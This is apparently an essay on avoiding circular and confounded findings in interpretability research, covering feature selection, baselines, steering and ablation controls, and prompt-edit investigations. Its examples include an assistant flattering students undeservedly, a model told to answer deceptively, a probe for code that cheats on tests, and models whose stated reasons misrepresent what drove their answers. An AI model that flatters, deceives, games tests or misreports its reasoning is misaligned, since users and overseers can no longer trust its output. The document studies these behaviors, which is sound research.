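Before opening the SAE, the investigator writes down her definition of the behavior, how she will test for its cause, the measure, the number of transcripts and the result that would count as a failure. For the essay assistant, the definition might be "at least two compliments in a reply to an essay that teachers graded below a pass". Without this record, she could adjust the definition after seeing the features, and nobody would count each adjustment as another search. For example, she could drop replies with mild praise because the flattery feature doesn't activate on them.

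She then divides the data by prompt family, meaning a group of transcripts that share an essay, a template or an origin. Suppose the 100 transcripts are ten replies to each of ten essays. In all ten replies to an essay on *Macbeth*, the assistant flatters the author and a feature for Shakespeare is active. If she assigns transcripts to the halves at random, about five of those replies go into each half, and the second half appears to confirm that Shakespeare causes praise. If she assigns whole essays and the *Macbeth* replies go into the first half, the second half has none of them and the feature fails the test.

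Families of replies to the same essay also make the effective sample smaller than the number of replies. With $m$ replies per essay and a correlation $\rho$ between a feature's activity in two replies to the same essay, the variance of a group's mean grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$, provided all the replies to an essay fall in the same group. With ten replies per essay and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5. The standard error rises from 0.2 to 0.47, and the useless feature with the largest difference would now show a difference of about 1.9 if the normal approximation held. Brain scans have the same problem because noise in one image carries over into the next. Kriegeskorte and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the data by whole scanning runs rather than putting alternate images in different halves.

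The investigator uses the first half of the transcripts to choose one feature and predict the direction of the difference. She then tests that prediction once on the second half. If it fails and she picks another feature, the second half has become part of the search, so she needs new transcripts to test the new candidate. She can choose five features at the start if she divides the allowed error rate among them.

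When data are scarce, a researcher can use cross-validation: she holds out one part of the data for testing, searches the rest, and repeats this until every part has served as the test. Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that she must redo the selection in each round. Choosing the feature once from all the data and cross-validating only the final measurement would repeat the mistake in the brain-scan demonstration. Because different rounds may choose different features, the average score describes the search procedure, not any one feature.

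### Repeating the selection on resampled data

A feature can pass a fair test on new data and still be an arbitrary choice. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) examines a case of this. Gao and colleagues (2025) had reported that a very small share of a language model's neurons could predict when the model would hallucinate. The team found these neurons with a sparse probe, a classifier whose training penalizes the size of its weights so that nearly all of them end up at zero. The neurons with nonzero weights were the "hallucination neurons".

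Cavus and colleagues repeated the procedure on two models from Google's Gemma family, using three sets of questions. Each model answered every question ten times, and they kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. In Gemma 3 4B, the probe selected between four and nine of 348,160 neurons. On held-out questions, it distinguished hallucinated answers from correct ones with a score of 0.81 for trivia, 0.97 for biomedicine and 0.63 for web searches, where 0.5 is guessing. Double dipping therefore does not explain the probe's accuracy.

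The choice of neurons was much less stable. Cavus and colleagues refitted the probe on five resampled versions of each training set and compared the neurons it chose. The overlap, counted as the neurons two selections share divided by all the neurons in either, averaged 0.47 for trivia, 0.69 for biomedicine and 0.45 for web searches. For two selections of ten neurons each, an overlap of 0.47 means they share six or seven. When the probe used a different penalty that spreads weight across similar neurons, at most a quarter of the original choices appeared among its top neurons, and for web searches none did.

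This happens because many neurons carry nearly the same information. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three sets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe left out. When several neurons are almost interchangeable, the penalty tends to make the probe keep one and drop the others, and small changes in the data determine which one it keeps. The probe as a whole is still useful. The one trained on trivia scored 0.87 on biomedical questions, even though a probe trained on those questions selected mostly different neurons.

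An intervention gave only weak evidence for the role of the chosen neurons. Setting them to zero reduced Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while setting random neurons from the same layers to zero reduced it to 48.2%. The significance test compared zeroing the chosen neurons with no intervention, so it doesn't show that they matter more than random ones. Cavus and colleagues also tested only two closely related models and describe their cutoffs, such as an overlap of 0.7, as rough guidelines.

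For the essay assistant, the investigator can rerun her whole search on, say, 50 resampled sets of essays and count how often each feature comes first. If "flattering the author" comes first 48 times, she has a stable candidate. If it comes first 12 times and "encouraging a beginner" comes first 10 times, she should report both. A feature that is stable within one SAE may still be absent from another SAE of the same model.

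### Shuffled labels and random networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis at the time, which did not correct for the number of voxels, found voxels that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to language models by running an interpretability method on a network that can't contain the mechanism the method is meant to find. If the method still finds it, chance is too weak a baseline for judging the method's findings on a real model.

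The comparison is a simple significance test. The investigator runs the full pipeline on the real model and records a score $T_{\text{obs}}$, such as a probe's accuracy or the largest difference among the features. She repeats the pipeline on $B$ scrambled versions and records a score $T_b$ for each. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 scrambled versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100, it is 0.0099. The test is valid for any number of versions, but it can't produce strong evidence with only a few.

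In the search through 24,576 features, she can shuffle the labels that mark which transcripts contain undeserved praise, rerun the search after each shuffle, and record the best difference. If the normal approximation is good, these best differences will cluster around 0.8, and a difference of 0.8 in the real data will look typical of chance. If the approximation is poor, the shuffles will still give the right figure for her data, including the effect of silent and correlated features. When all the replies to an essay have the same label, she should shuffle the labels between essays, because shuffling them between individual replies would separate related replies and underestimate the differences chance can produce.

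A randomly initialized network is a stricter baseline than random guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes an experiment in which linear probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 movie-review sentences from each layer of BERT, an older language model. Every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The gap was widening in the later layers, however.

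Random networks do well because they still convert different words into different numbers, so a probe can detect the word "dreadful" even if the network has learned nothing about reviews. Probes for parts of speech gave a similar result, with only the middle layers of the trained model doing better than the random copies. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The researchers randomized the model's layers but kept its learned word representations, which accounted for about 45% of the variation in location before any layer processed them. The trained layers added a little to this, and the gain was clearly significant by the end of the model.

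Shuffling the labels shows whether a search has found more than chance would produce. Repeating the search on a network with random weights shows whether the model's training contributed anything beyond the words in the text. The essay assistant's flattering replies contain words like "insightful", so a probe could separate them from frank ones even in a network that had never learned to flatter. For an SAE, the investigator has to train a second SAE on the random network's activations, since the original would not fit them. If the random network matches the result, the trained model may still use the information, but the result gives no evidence that it does.

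### When early results decide the next experiment

A single split assumes that the investigator plans a test, runs it and stops. In practice she may check the results after 100 runs, continue if they are unclear, and focus on the kinds of prompts that look most interesting. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (July 2026) gives a method for keeping the statistics valid under these conditions. It applies to any score between 0 and 1 obtained by changing the model's internal computation and measuring the result, such as the share of a behavior that survives the change.

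For a number of runs fixed in advance, a standard formula gives a 95% interval of ±0.05 after 738 runs. That interval is valid for one look. An investigator who looks after every run and stops when she likes the answer will be wrong more often than 5% of the time. The method therefore divides the permitted error over all possible stopping points:

$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

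Here $b_n$ is the half-width of the interval after $n$ runs, and $\delta$ is the total error rate, such as 0.05. After 738 runs the interval is about ±0.11, roughly twice as wide, but she may check the results as often as she wants. A more elaborate version narrows the interval when the scores vary little. In a test on GPT-2 Small, the simple version needed 1,875 runs to establish that 13 attention heads restored at least 90% of a behavior, and the elaborate version needed 102.

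Concentrating on interesting prompts also biases the measured overall rate. Suppose poems make up 10% of what students submit, and the assistant gives undeserved praise to 80% of poems and 20% of everything else. The true overall rate is 26%. If the investigator draws half her prompts from the normal mix and half from poems alone, 55% of her sample will be poems, and she will measure 53%. To correct this, she weights each result by how common its type is in the normal mix divided by how common it is in her sample. Poems get a weight of 0.1/0.55, or 0.18, and other texts get 0.9/0.45, or 2. The weighted average is 26%, which matches the true rate. She can keep changing which prompts she emphasizes, as long as she decides before seeing each result and always draws a fixed share from the normal mix, which limits how large the weights can grow.

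If she chooses the best of $K$ candidates, the simplest correction is to divide $\delta$ by $K$. For 24,576 features, this makes the fixed-sample interval about 1.9 times as wide, so the same precision takes nearly four times as many runs. The intervals show only how precisely she has measured an effect for the chosen score and the declared mix of prompts, not whether she has measured the right thing.

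### What a split cannot fix

Testing on new data can reveal that a feature looked good by luck, but not that its label is wrong. Suppose a feature auto-labeled "flattering the author" responds to any feedback on a student's work, and the assistant's flattering replies contain more feedback than its other replies. The feature will separate flattering replies from the others as well in the new transcripts as it did in the old ones. This result supports a connection between the feature and the flattery, but the investigator may report it as support for the label.

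Splitting the data does not remove a confound, meaning something else that varies along with the behavior, if it is present in both halves. If weak essays come mostly from first-year students, a feature for "first-year student" will predict praise in every sample from that university, and more transcripts will only make the investigator more confident that the feature is the cause. The behavior itself can also be a confound. A feature that is active on the word "insightful" will be active wherever the assistant has written it, so she should measure activity before the reply begins to find what led to the praise.

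*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* separates this problem from double dipping, which produces findings that don't replicate. Confounded findings do replicate, but they add nothing because something already known accounts for them. The paper proposes comparing the new explanation with a benchmark that includes the known factors, rather than only with randomness, as many studies do. For the essay assistant, the investigator could match flattering and frank replies on the student's year, the subject and the essay's length, then see whether the feature still distinguishes them. This controls only for the factors she thought to include.

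A larger sample also doesn't help us choose between explanations that fit equally well. If two neurons that predict hallucination are nearly identical, both will predict which new answers are hallucinated, and neither will stay ahead for long. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit and looking for an experiment that would distinguish them.

Finally, splitting the data doesn't help if the tool labels both halves. If the SAE labeled every reply as flattering or frank, the feature it used will predict those labels well in both halves, even if no essay appears in both. The second half becomes a test when teachers who haven't seen the SAE's output label the replies in it instead.

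## Testing a named cause by steering and ablation

Defenders of an interpretability result usually answer the charge of circularity by saying they tested the result by intervention. They removed or strengthened the feature, and the behavior changed as expected from the label. The test could have failed, because the behavior might have stayed the same.

For the essay assistant, the defense holds as long as teachers count the compliments after the ablation, because the SAE plays no part in the counting. But even a test that can fail is weak evidence if it would usually succeed when the claim is false, as some interventions would.

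The four possible results support different conclusions:

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation leaves the praise unchanged | The praise doesn't depend on this feature alone | Whether other components made up for the loss |
| Ablation reduces the praise | The praise depends on something the ablation removed | Whether the label describes it, and whether removing something else would do the same |
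| Steering adds no praise | The direction doesn't produce praise at this layer and strength | Whether the feature detects flattery in text without producing it |
| Steering adds praise | The direction can produce praise | Whether the model uses it in ordinary replies, and whether the label is right |

### When ablation changes nothing

An ablation that barely changes the behavior counts against the claim unless other components compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer from a language model increased the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation in many later layers of several models, though it was noisy and its size varied between attention heads. The flattery feature could therefore drive the praise in every ordinary reply, and removing it might still change little because other components replace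 its effect.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this compensation exists before any ablation. In each of the four models they studied, which judged whether statements were true or false, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Other neurons, which they call counterweights, opposed the verdict in the unmodified model. As the researchers weakened the main neurons, the counterweights opposed the verdict less and eventually supported it.

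Suppose the flattery feature adds 3 units to the score of a compliment, and a counterweight responds to the feature by subtracting 1. Removing the feature also removes the counterweight's response, so the score falls by 2. That drop correctly measures the feature's overall effect on the score, but it understates the feature's direct effect, which is 3.

The amount of signal an ablation removes also depends on how the researcher does it. Ahmad and colleagues measure this with a dose. They take a prompt and a matched prompt with the opposite outcome, and record the component's activity on both. If $m$ is the midpoint of the two values, $\Delta$ is the second value minus the first, and $v$ is the value the researcher sets, then the dose is

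$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the component at its normal value, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the value from the matched prompt. Suppose the flattery feature has activity 10 on an essay that receives praise and 4 on a matched essay that receives a frank reply. Then $m = 7$ and $\Delta = -6$. Setting the feature to zero is a dose of about −2.3, well past the −1 that corresponds to the frank reply. The ablation may therefore test a state that neither essay would produce.

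Of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues had selected components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. The response was roughly linear only for doses between −1 and 1. An investigator who gets a null result should therefore try several doses, and also ablate the feature together with components that might replace it, before dropping the claim.

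### Edits that work at random locations

A successful intervention is harder to interpret. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked whether changing a model's behavior by editing one part shows that the part is responsible for the behavior. They started with an earlier method for making a model more truthful and applied it to Alpaca-7B, an open model with 1,024 attention heads. Their data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

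The earlier method trains a probe on each head to distinguish truthful from untruthful answers and keeps the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. For each of these heads, it computes the difference between the average activations on truthful and untruthful answers. It then adds that direction to the head's activations while the model writes, scaled by how much they normally vary along it. The replies became more truthful and stayed informative. Wang and Veitch repeated the procedure on 16 sets of 16 random heads. Steering the random heads worked much worse and often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. The p-value for the difference was $1.6 \times 10^{-8}$.

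The chosen heads beat a random control, but the method used the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the edits. A head whose activations separate the answers poorly gets a noisy steering direction, so its edit may fail even if a better edit at that head would work.

Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best edit at each location. They treated each truthful answer as preferred to an untruthful one and trained the model to favor the preferred answers, a standard way of aligning a whole model. To confine the change to a set of heads $S$, they trained only an addition to the activations that leave each layer:

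$$r' = r + \langle a, o \rangle \sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h$$

Here $r$ is the layer's normal output, $o$ contains the outputs of all its heads, and $W_h$ is the matrix through which head $h$ writes to the rest of the model. Training finds the direction $b_h$ to add at each head and the weights $a$, which set how strongly the directions are added for the current text.

Applying these edits to the 16 heads chosen by the probes improved the model about as much as training that wasn't restricted to particular heads. The random sets, which had failed earlier, were often just as good. Wang and Veitch then edited single heads, 24 of them chosen at random. Five of these edits matched the fully aligned model, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy.

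If that rate held across the model, about 213 of the 1,024 heads would pass the test, so a successful edit at one head would be weak evidence that the model handles truthfulness there. The estimate is rough because it comes from 24 heads, one model and one behavior. Restricting the edit to chosen heads limits where it writes, but its strength $\langle a, o \rangle$ can depend on every head in the layer. An edit at a random head may therefore work partly because it uses information from the other heads.

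The chosen heads kept a small advantage when Wang and Veitch measured the probability of fixed multiple-choice answers instead of the truthfulness of written replies. These heads may have some connection with what the model represents about truth, but Wang and Veitch don't consider the advantage rigorous evidence of one. They conclude that a successful edit by itself shows only that editing that location can change the behavior.

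Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, had earlier found a similar gap for facts. They tested GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on 652 facts it already knew, such as the country where a university is located. They located each fact with Causal Tracing, which adds noise to the subject's name so that the model loses the answer, restores the original activations at a few layers, and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. They then edited the weights of one layer to make the model state a false answer.

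If a fact is stored where the tracing effect is largest, edits should work best there. But the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the editing method's default, and near zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. In other versions of the task, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, the tracing effect added at most 3.2 percentage points.

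Part of the explanation is that nearly every edit worked. Average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. This also means that a successful edit doesn't show where the model stores the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model accumulates in others. They still think Causal Tracing shows where the activations carry a fact, which is a separate question.

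### A direction that works under the wrong label

Even if the investigator has found a direction that the model uses, the auto-label may describe it wrongly. Labels usually come from the texts that activate a feature, while steering changes what the model writes next. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows that the texts that activate a feature often differ from the text it makes the model write. One feature in a Gemma 2 model was active on the word "primary". Strengthening it moderately made the model write about a teacher, and strengthening it further made the model write "school" over and over, as if continuing a text that had just said "primary".

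Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which raise the probability of particular words. Early-layer features mostly behaved like input features and late-layer features like output features, and few scored highly as both. When they discarded features with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold. So if steering with the feature labeled "flattering the author" doesn't add compliments, the label may still correctly describe the texts that activate it.

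The opposite error is to accept a label because steering works. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a steering vector built to favor correct answers. In Gemma-3-4B, the vector favored whichever answer the model already gave the higher probability, even when that answer was wrong. An investigator who tested only questions where the correct answer was already more probable would have confirmed the label "correctness".

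An edit can also produce the predicted behavior by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) explain how with a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disk of radius 1. Combining the horizontal coordinate of a point at the right edge with the vertical coordinate of a point at the top gives a point about 1.41 from the center, outside the disk, although both coordinates come from natural activations.

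Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention, including replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, moved activations away from their natural distribution. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But in small networks they built for the purpose, unnatural activations switched on hidden pathways, and the output matched the hypothesis for the wrong reason. Those networks show that the problem is possible, but not how common it is in language models.

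### What a probe reads and what the model uses

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested the features behind an accurate probe. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. A probe on the model's activations separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. They then used an SAE with 16,384 features to break the probe's direction into parts.

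They ranked the features in two ways. One ranking used $|w \cdot d_i|$, which measures how closely the direction $d_i$ of feature $i$ aligns with the probe's weights $w$. The other used gradients to estimate how much a small change in each feature would shift the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the features most aligned with the probe were still not among those to which the output is most sensitive.

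Tiwari and colleagues next ablated three equal-sized groups of features. The shared features were at the top of both rankings, the probe-only features were at the top of only the probe ranking, and the third group was random.

| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 13% with 16 features, 27% with 54 | 0.05 |
| Probe-only | 6% | 0.24 |
| Random | 1% | Near zero |

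An investigator who judged the ablations by the probe's reading would have picked the wrong group. Removing feature $i$ subtracts $f_i d_i$ from the activations, where $f_i$ is the feature's activity, so a set of features $S$ changes the reading $w \cdot h$ by

$$-\sum_{i \in S} f_i \,(w \cdot d_i)$$

The researchers had chosen the probe-only features because $|w \cdot d_i|$ was large. If these features are active and their contributions don't cancel, ablating them has to change the probe's reading. That change would have seemed to confirm them as the cause, whether or not the model used them. Only the model's answers could show that the shared features mattered more.

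The shared features had a built-in advantage, because the second ranking used the same preference for "True" over "False" that decided whether an answer had flipped. When Tiwari and colleagues chose features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half, shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and probe-only ones 8.5%, a smaller gap than before. Random features flipped 1.0%. The advantage doesn't fully explain the shared features' effect, since the features at the top of the gradient ranking alone flipped only 5.4% of answers. The probe's reading isn't always misleading, though. Of the 16-feature sets, the one chosen by combining alignment with activity flipped the most answers, 17.6%, and also moved the reading most.

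The direction of the flips raises doubts about calling these features "truthfulness". In a run on 800 statements, ablating the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy under the deceptive instruction fell from 40% to 33%. Ablation made the model more likely to answer "False" regardless of the statement, rather than making it more honest or simply better at deceiving.

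Ablating more features didn't always have more effect. The flip rate rose to 31% with 96 shared features and fell to 10% with all 126, because the last 30 pushed the answer in the opposite direction. So a null result from ablating a large set doesn't show that each feature in it has no effect. These results come from one model, one layer and one SAE.

### The "cryptographic keys" feature

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, describe an explanation that looked convincing and then failed. They tested GPT-2 Small, an older model with 124 million parameters, on a standard task in which it should continue a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model was right on 239 of 300 prompts. They then searched an SAE with 24,576 features for ones that were more active when the model failed.

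Feature 17,491 ranked first, with an average activity of 10.28 on failed prompts and 0.18 on successful ones, a standardized difference of 2.93. With 61 failures and 239 successes, the largest difference expected by chance among 24,576 features unrelated to failure is about 0.6 under the normal approximation. Neuronpedia's auto-labels for the feature referred to encryption and cryptographic keys. It was nearly inactive unless the object in the sentence was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object (93.3%) and on 7.5% of the rest.

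Together, these facts suggested that the word "keys" activates a concept from cryptography, which interferes with working out who received the object. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested this explanation in three ways.

They first ablated the feature at every position in the 45 prompts. If the feature caused the failures, accuracy should have risen toward the 92.5% seen on the other prompts, or about 42 correct answers. Instead it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. A change of one prompt means little, but the lack of recovery rules out the simple explanation that this feature alone caused the failures. The researchers leave three possibilities open: the feature may be a side effect of reading "keys", several features may share the effect, or the damage may happen at an earlier layer.

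The second test was a baseline without the SAE. A simple classifier that predicted failure from the model's 768 raw activations scored 0.929. The 100 SAE features with the largest differences scored 0.927, and feature 17,491 alone scored 0.839. The SAE made the signal easier to name but did not improve the prediction of failure.

For the third test, they regenerated the prompts with different random seeds and repeated the search. Across five runs, including the original, the failure rate on "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%. Feature 17,491 ranked first only in the original run. Feature 7,536 ranked first in two of the remaining runs, and two other features ranked first once each. These three features had all been in the original top five, with standardized differences between 2.78 and 2.90, so the search had picked one of several features with nearly equal differences.

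The finding about the prompt held up. The generator drew the objects at random, so comparing "the keys" with the other seven objects works much like editing the prompt, and it needs no SAE. The claim about the internal state did not hold up. If Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi had recorded "interference from cryptographic keys" as the reference cause and scored the SAE against it, the SAE would have received a perfect score for an explanation that its own ablation contradicts.

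The study covers one layer of a small model, and the ablation removed one feature at a time. Compensation is possible, since Ahmad and colleagues found counterweights among the attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses for the same task. A more complicated explanation could therefore still be right, but someone would have to state and test it.

### Controls for an intervention

An investigator who steers or ablates the flattery feature can make the result much more informative with five controls.

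- Compare the feature with random directions of equal size. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), researchers steered a model toward or away from a type of story event, and a random direction alone lowered the event's rate by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The chosen direction still did far better, but a comparison with no steering would have misjudged its effect. One random direction is too few to show what random directions usually do. When the claim concerns a location, each random location should also get its own best edit, as in Wang and Veitch.

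- Compare it with matched features, which are about as active on the same replies but have different labels. For the essay assistant, a good match would be "encouraging a beginner". Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, use a related test. A direction for Paris must make words about Paris more probable relative to words about Tokyo, and the direction for Tokyo must do the reverse.

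- Keep the activations at normal strengths. Some experiments multiply a feature's activity by as much as 15, as Grant and colleagues point out. Wu and colleagues set the strength as a fraction of the activations' usual length, because the same raw setting moved them by between 12% and 27% depending on the model. They chose the layer and strength on some concepts and reported results on others. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* shows how to check the outcome: its experiments (2026) kept the length of the edited activations within 0.91 to 1.10 times the original, against a natural range of 0.90 to 1.11. An equally small edit at the next position in the text had no such effect on the model's stated confidence.

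- Measure side effects. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the effect of steering rose with strength and then fell as the output deteriorated. If ablating the flattery feature makes the assistant write two-word replies, the compliments will disappear along with everything else. The investigator should check that the replies are still fluent, still mention the factual errors, and are about as long as before. She should also check that deserved praise for strong essays hasn't vanished.

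- Measure the outcome outside the tool. Teachers who don't know which replies came from the altered model should count the compliments. Tiwari and colleagues show what can happen otherwise in a second experiment, with a probe for code that cheats on tests. Ablating 50 SAE features changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions when the probe read the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, but only 2.1% when it read the activations themselves.

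## Establishing the cause without the tool

In the "cryptographic keys" case, only the claim about the prompt held up, and it needed no SAE. Investigators can also find the causes of many natural behaviors without one. They can edit the prompt to see whether the behavior changes, or they can search the training data for the behavior's origin and, if they have the resources, retrain the model without the suspect data. Neither method uses the model's activations, so errors in an SAE's dictionary or labels can't affect the result. Anyone who can prompt a model can test edited prompts, but usually only the developer can search or change the training data.

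### Running a prompt investigation

Karvonen and colleagues automated prompt counterfactuals in a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). An investigator can follow the same steps by hand.

The pipeline begins by drawing 30 replies from the model to each of several thousand prompts. A single odd reply may be a fluke, so the repeated samples are used to estimate roughly how often the behavior occurs. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Many WildChat prompts are automated requests that share a template, so Karvonen and colleagues keep at most five prompts with the same opening so that one template doesn't supply a large part of the findings.

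Claude Opus 4.6 then reads each prompt with all its replies and rates how unexpected the behavior is. If the rating is at least 3 out of 5 and the behavior occurs in at least 30% of the replies, Opus writes a yes/no question that a reader can answer from a single reply. For the essay assistant, the question might be "Does the reply give the author at least two compliments?" The question stays the same for the rest of the investigation, so nobody can adjust the definition of the behavior to suit the results.

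Next, an agent that also runs on Opus proposes causes and tests them. For each test, it edits the prompt and samples 30 new replies, and a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers the frozen question about each reply. The share of "yes" answers is the behavior's rate under that edit. The agent tries five to eight edits in a shorter version of the pipeline and ten to fifteen in a thorough one, which must also test the most plausible rival causes.

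Finally, a judge reads the whole record and scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. It checks whether the frozen question captures the behavior, whether each edit matches its description, and whether the edits isolate the cause. For the thorough version, Karvonen and colleagues keep investigations that average at least 8 out of 10 across five scores. The judge is Opus 4.6 again, so it may share the agent's mistakes, but its scores don't affect the measured rates. An investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the Claude models, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

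Thirty replies give a coarse measurement. If the behavior's rate is $p_1$ before an edit and $p_2$ after it, with $n$ replies to each version, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With 30 replies to each version and rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is about 13 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues therefore count an edit as changing the behavior only if the rate moves by at least 50 points, and as having no effect if it moves by at most 15. They leave out edits that fall in between. With 300 replies to each version, the standard error would fall to about 4 points, and an investigator could detect smaller effects.

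The pipeline also involves mild double dipping, because it takes the starting rate from the same 30 replies that led Opus to flag the behavior. A behavior that really occurs in 20% of replies will reach the 30% cutoff by chance about 13% of the time, and even an edit that does nothing will then seem to reduce it. The 50-point threshold makes this harmless for strong effects. An investigator looking for weaker effects should measure the starting rate on a new batch of replies to the unedited prompt.

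### A function with misleading names

The programming error by Gemma-3-27B, described earlier, shows how much a series of edits can establish. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first input, "max", rounds down, and adds its second input, "min". The fraction is at least 0 and less than 1, so with the inputs 10 and 2, the product rounds down to a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma usually told the user that the result would be from 2 to 9.

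The investigation recorded these error rates:

| Edit to the prompt | Replies with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Both names changed, to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| "max" changed to "a", "min" kept | 17% |
| "min" changed to "offset", "max" kept | 7% |
| Both names changed, to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Both names changed, to "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Rest of the program removed | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what each number does | 73% |
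| Request added to look for bugs | 43% |

The function came from a 50-line animation script. Gemma still made the error without the rest of the script, so it didn't need that context. Changing the names nearly eliminated the error, and other names that suggest an upper and a lower limit produced it more often than neutral names did.

In this prompt, the names "max" and "min" cause most of the errors only when they appear together. The error rate is 3% with neutral names. Keeping only "max" adds 4 points and keeping only "min" adds 14, so both names would give about 21% if their effects simply added up. The actual rate is 87%. An investigator who changed only "max" would have seen the rate fall to 17% and might have named "max" as the cause, while a colleague who changed only "min" would have had just as much reason to name "min".

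The edit that replaces "min" with "offset" removes a misleading name but also adds a helpful one, since the function adds that number as an offset. The 7% may partly reflect this hint. Changing "min" to "b" would have removed the misleading name without adding a hint.

### Why the rates count and the explanation doesn't

CHIVE also produces a written explanation of each behavior. Its explanation for the function is that the two names create an expectation strong enough to override Gemma's correct reasoning. The rates support the part about the names, but none of the edits tested the claim about overriding, which concerns the model's internal computation.

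A rival explanation, that Gemma noticed the odd naming and avoided calling it a bug to stay helpful, was also rejected because the error persisted in 43% of replies when the user asked for bugs. But asking for bugs also cut the error rate by 44 points, which could as easily be partial support for the rival explanation. By the pipeline's own thresholds, a drop of that size counts as neither an effect nor the absence of one.

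The frozen question is whether the reply gives the wrong range, and the answer is "no" both for replies that give the right range and for replies that give none. The answers also can't establish, then, that Gemma identified the range correctly 97% of the time under neutral names, as the explanation claims.

Because explanations can be wrong in these ways, Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured rates instead. Anyone with access to the model can rerun an edit, and the result doesn't depend on who thought of it. A weaker model running the investigation may find fewer interesting causes, but the rates it measures are just as valid.

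Karvonen and colleagues also tried grading explanations directly and found it unreliable, because an explanation often named something close to the tested cause without matching it. Restricting the test to behaviors with one unmistakable trigger made grading easier. But they call that test "somewhat circular", because the same pipeline wrote both the explanations they trained models on and the answers they graded against.

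Asking a model for its reasons cannot replace editing the prompt. In one experiment, users described a personal conflict, said whether they thought the person in the story was at fault, and asked for a verdict. Karvonen and colleagues collected 150 cases in which the user's opinion had strongly affected the verdict and 150 in which it had made little difference. They then asked two models for the reason behind each verdict. Qwen3-8B, which had given the verdicts, named the user's opinion in 1% of cases in each group. Claude Opus 4.8, reading the same transcripts, named it in every case in both groups. Removing the opinion and sampling again was the only way to tell the groups apart.

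A model's written reasoning can mislead in the same way. When a user gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked for a story about two of them, it chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 replies, and in its reasoning it attributed the choice to the show's popularity. The show was first in the list. When the investigating agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in 4 of 30 replies.

### Edits that mislead

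An edit can change more than the investigator intends. Deleting "I worked on this for three weeks" from a student's message also makes the message shorter and less personal. If the assistant then gives fewer compliments, any of these changes could be the cause. A better edit replaces the sentence with one of similar length and tone that doesn't mention effort, such as "I wrote this in the library on Tuesday."

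In CHIVE, a model compares the two versions of each prompt, describes the difference and flags edits that changed several things at once. This filter removes about a tenth of the edits. The model isn't shown the edit's effect, because its description could then give the effect away.

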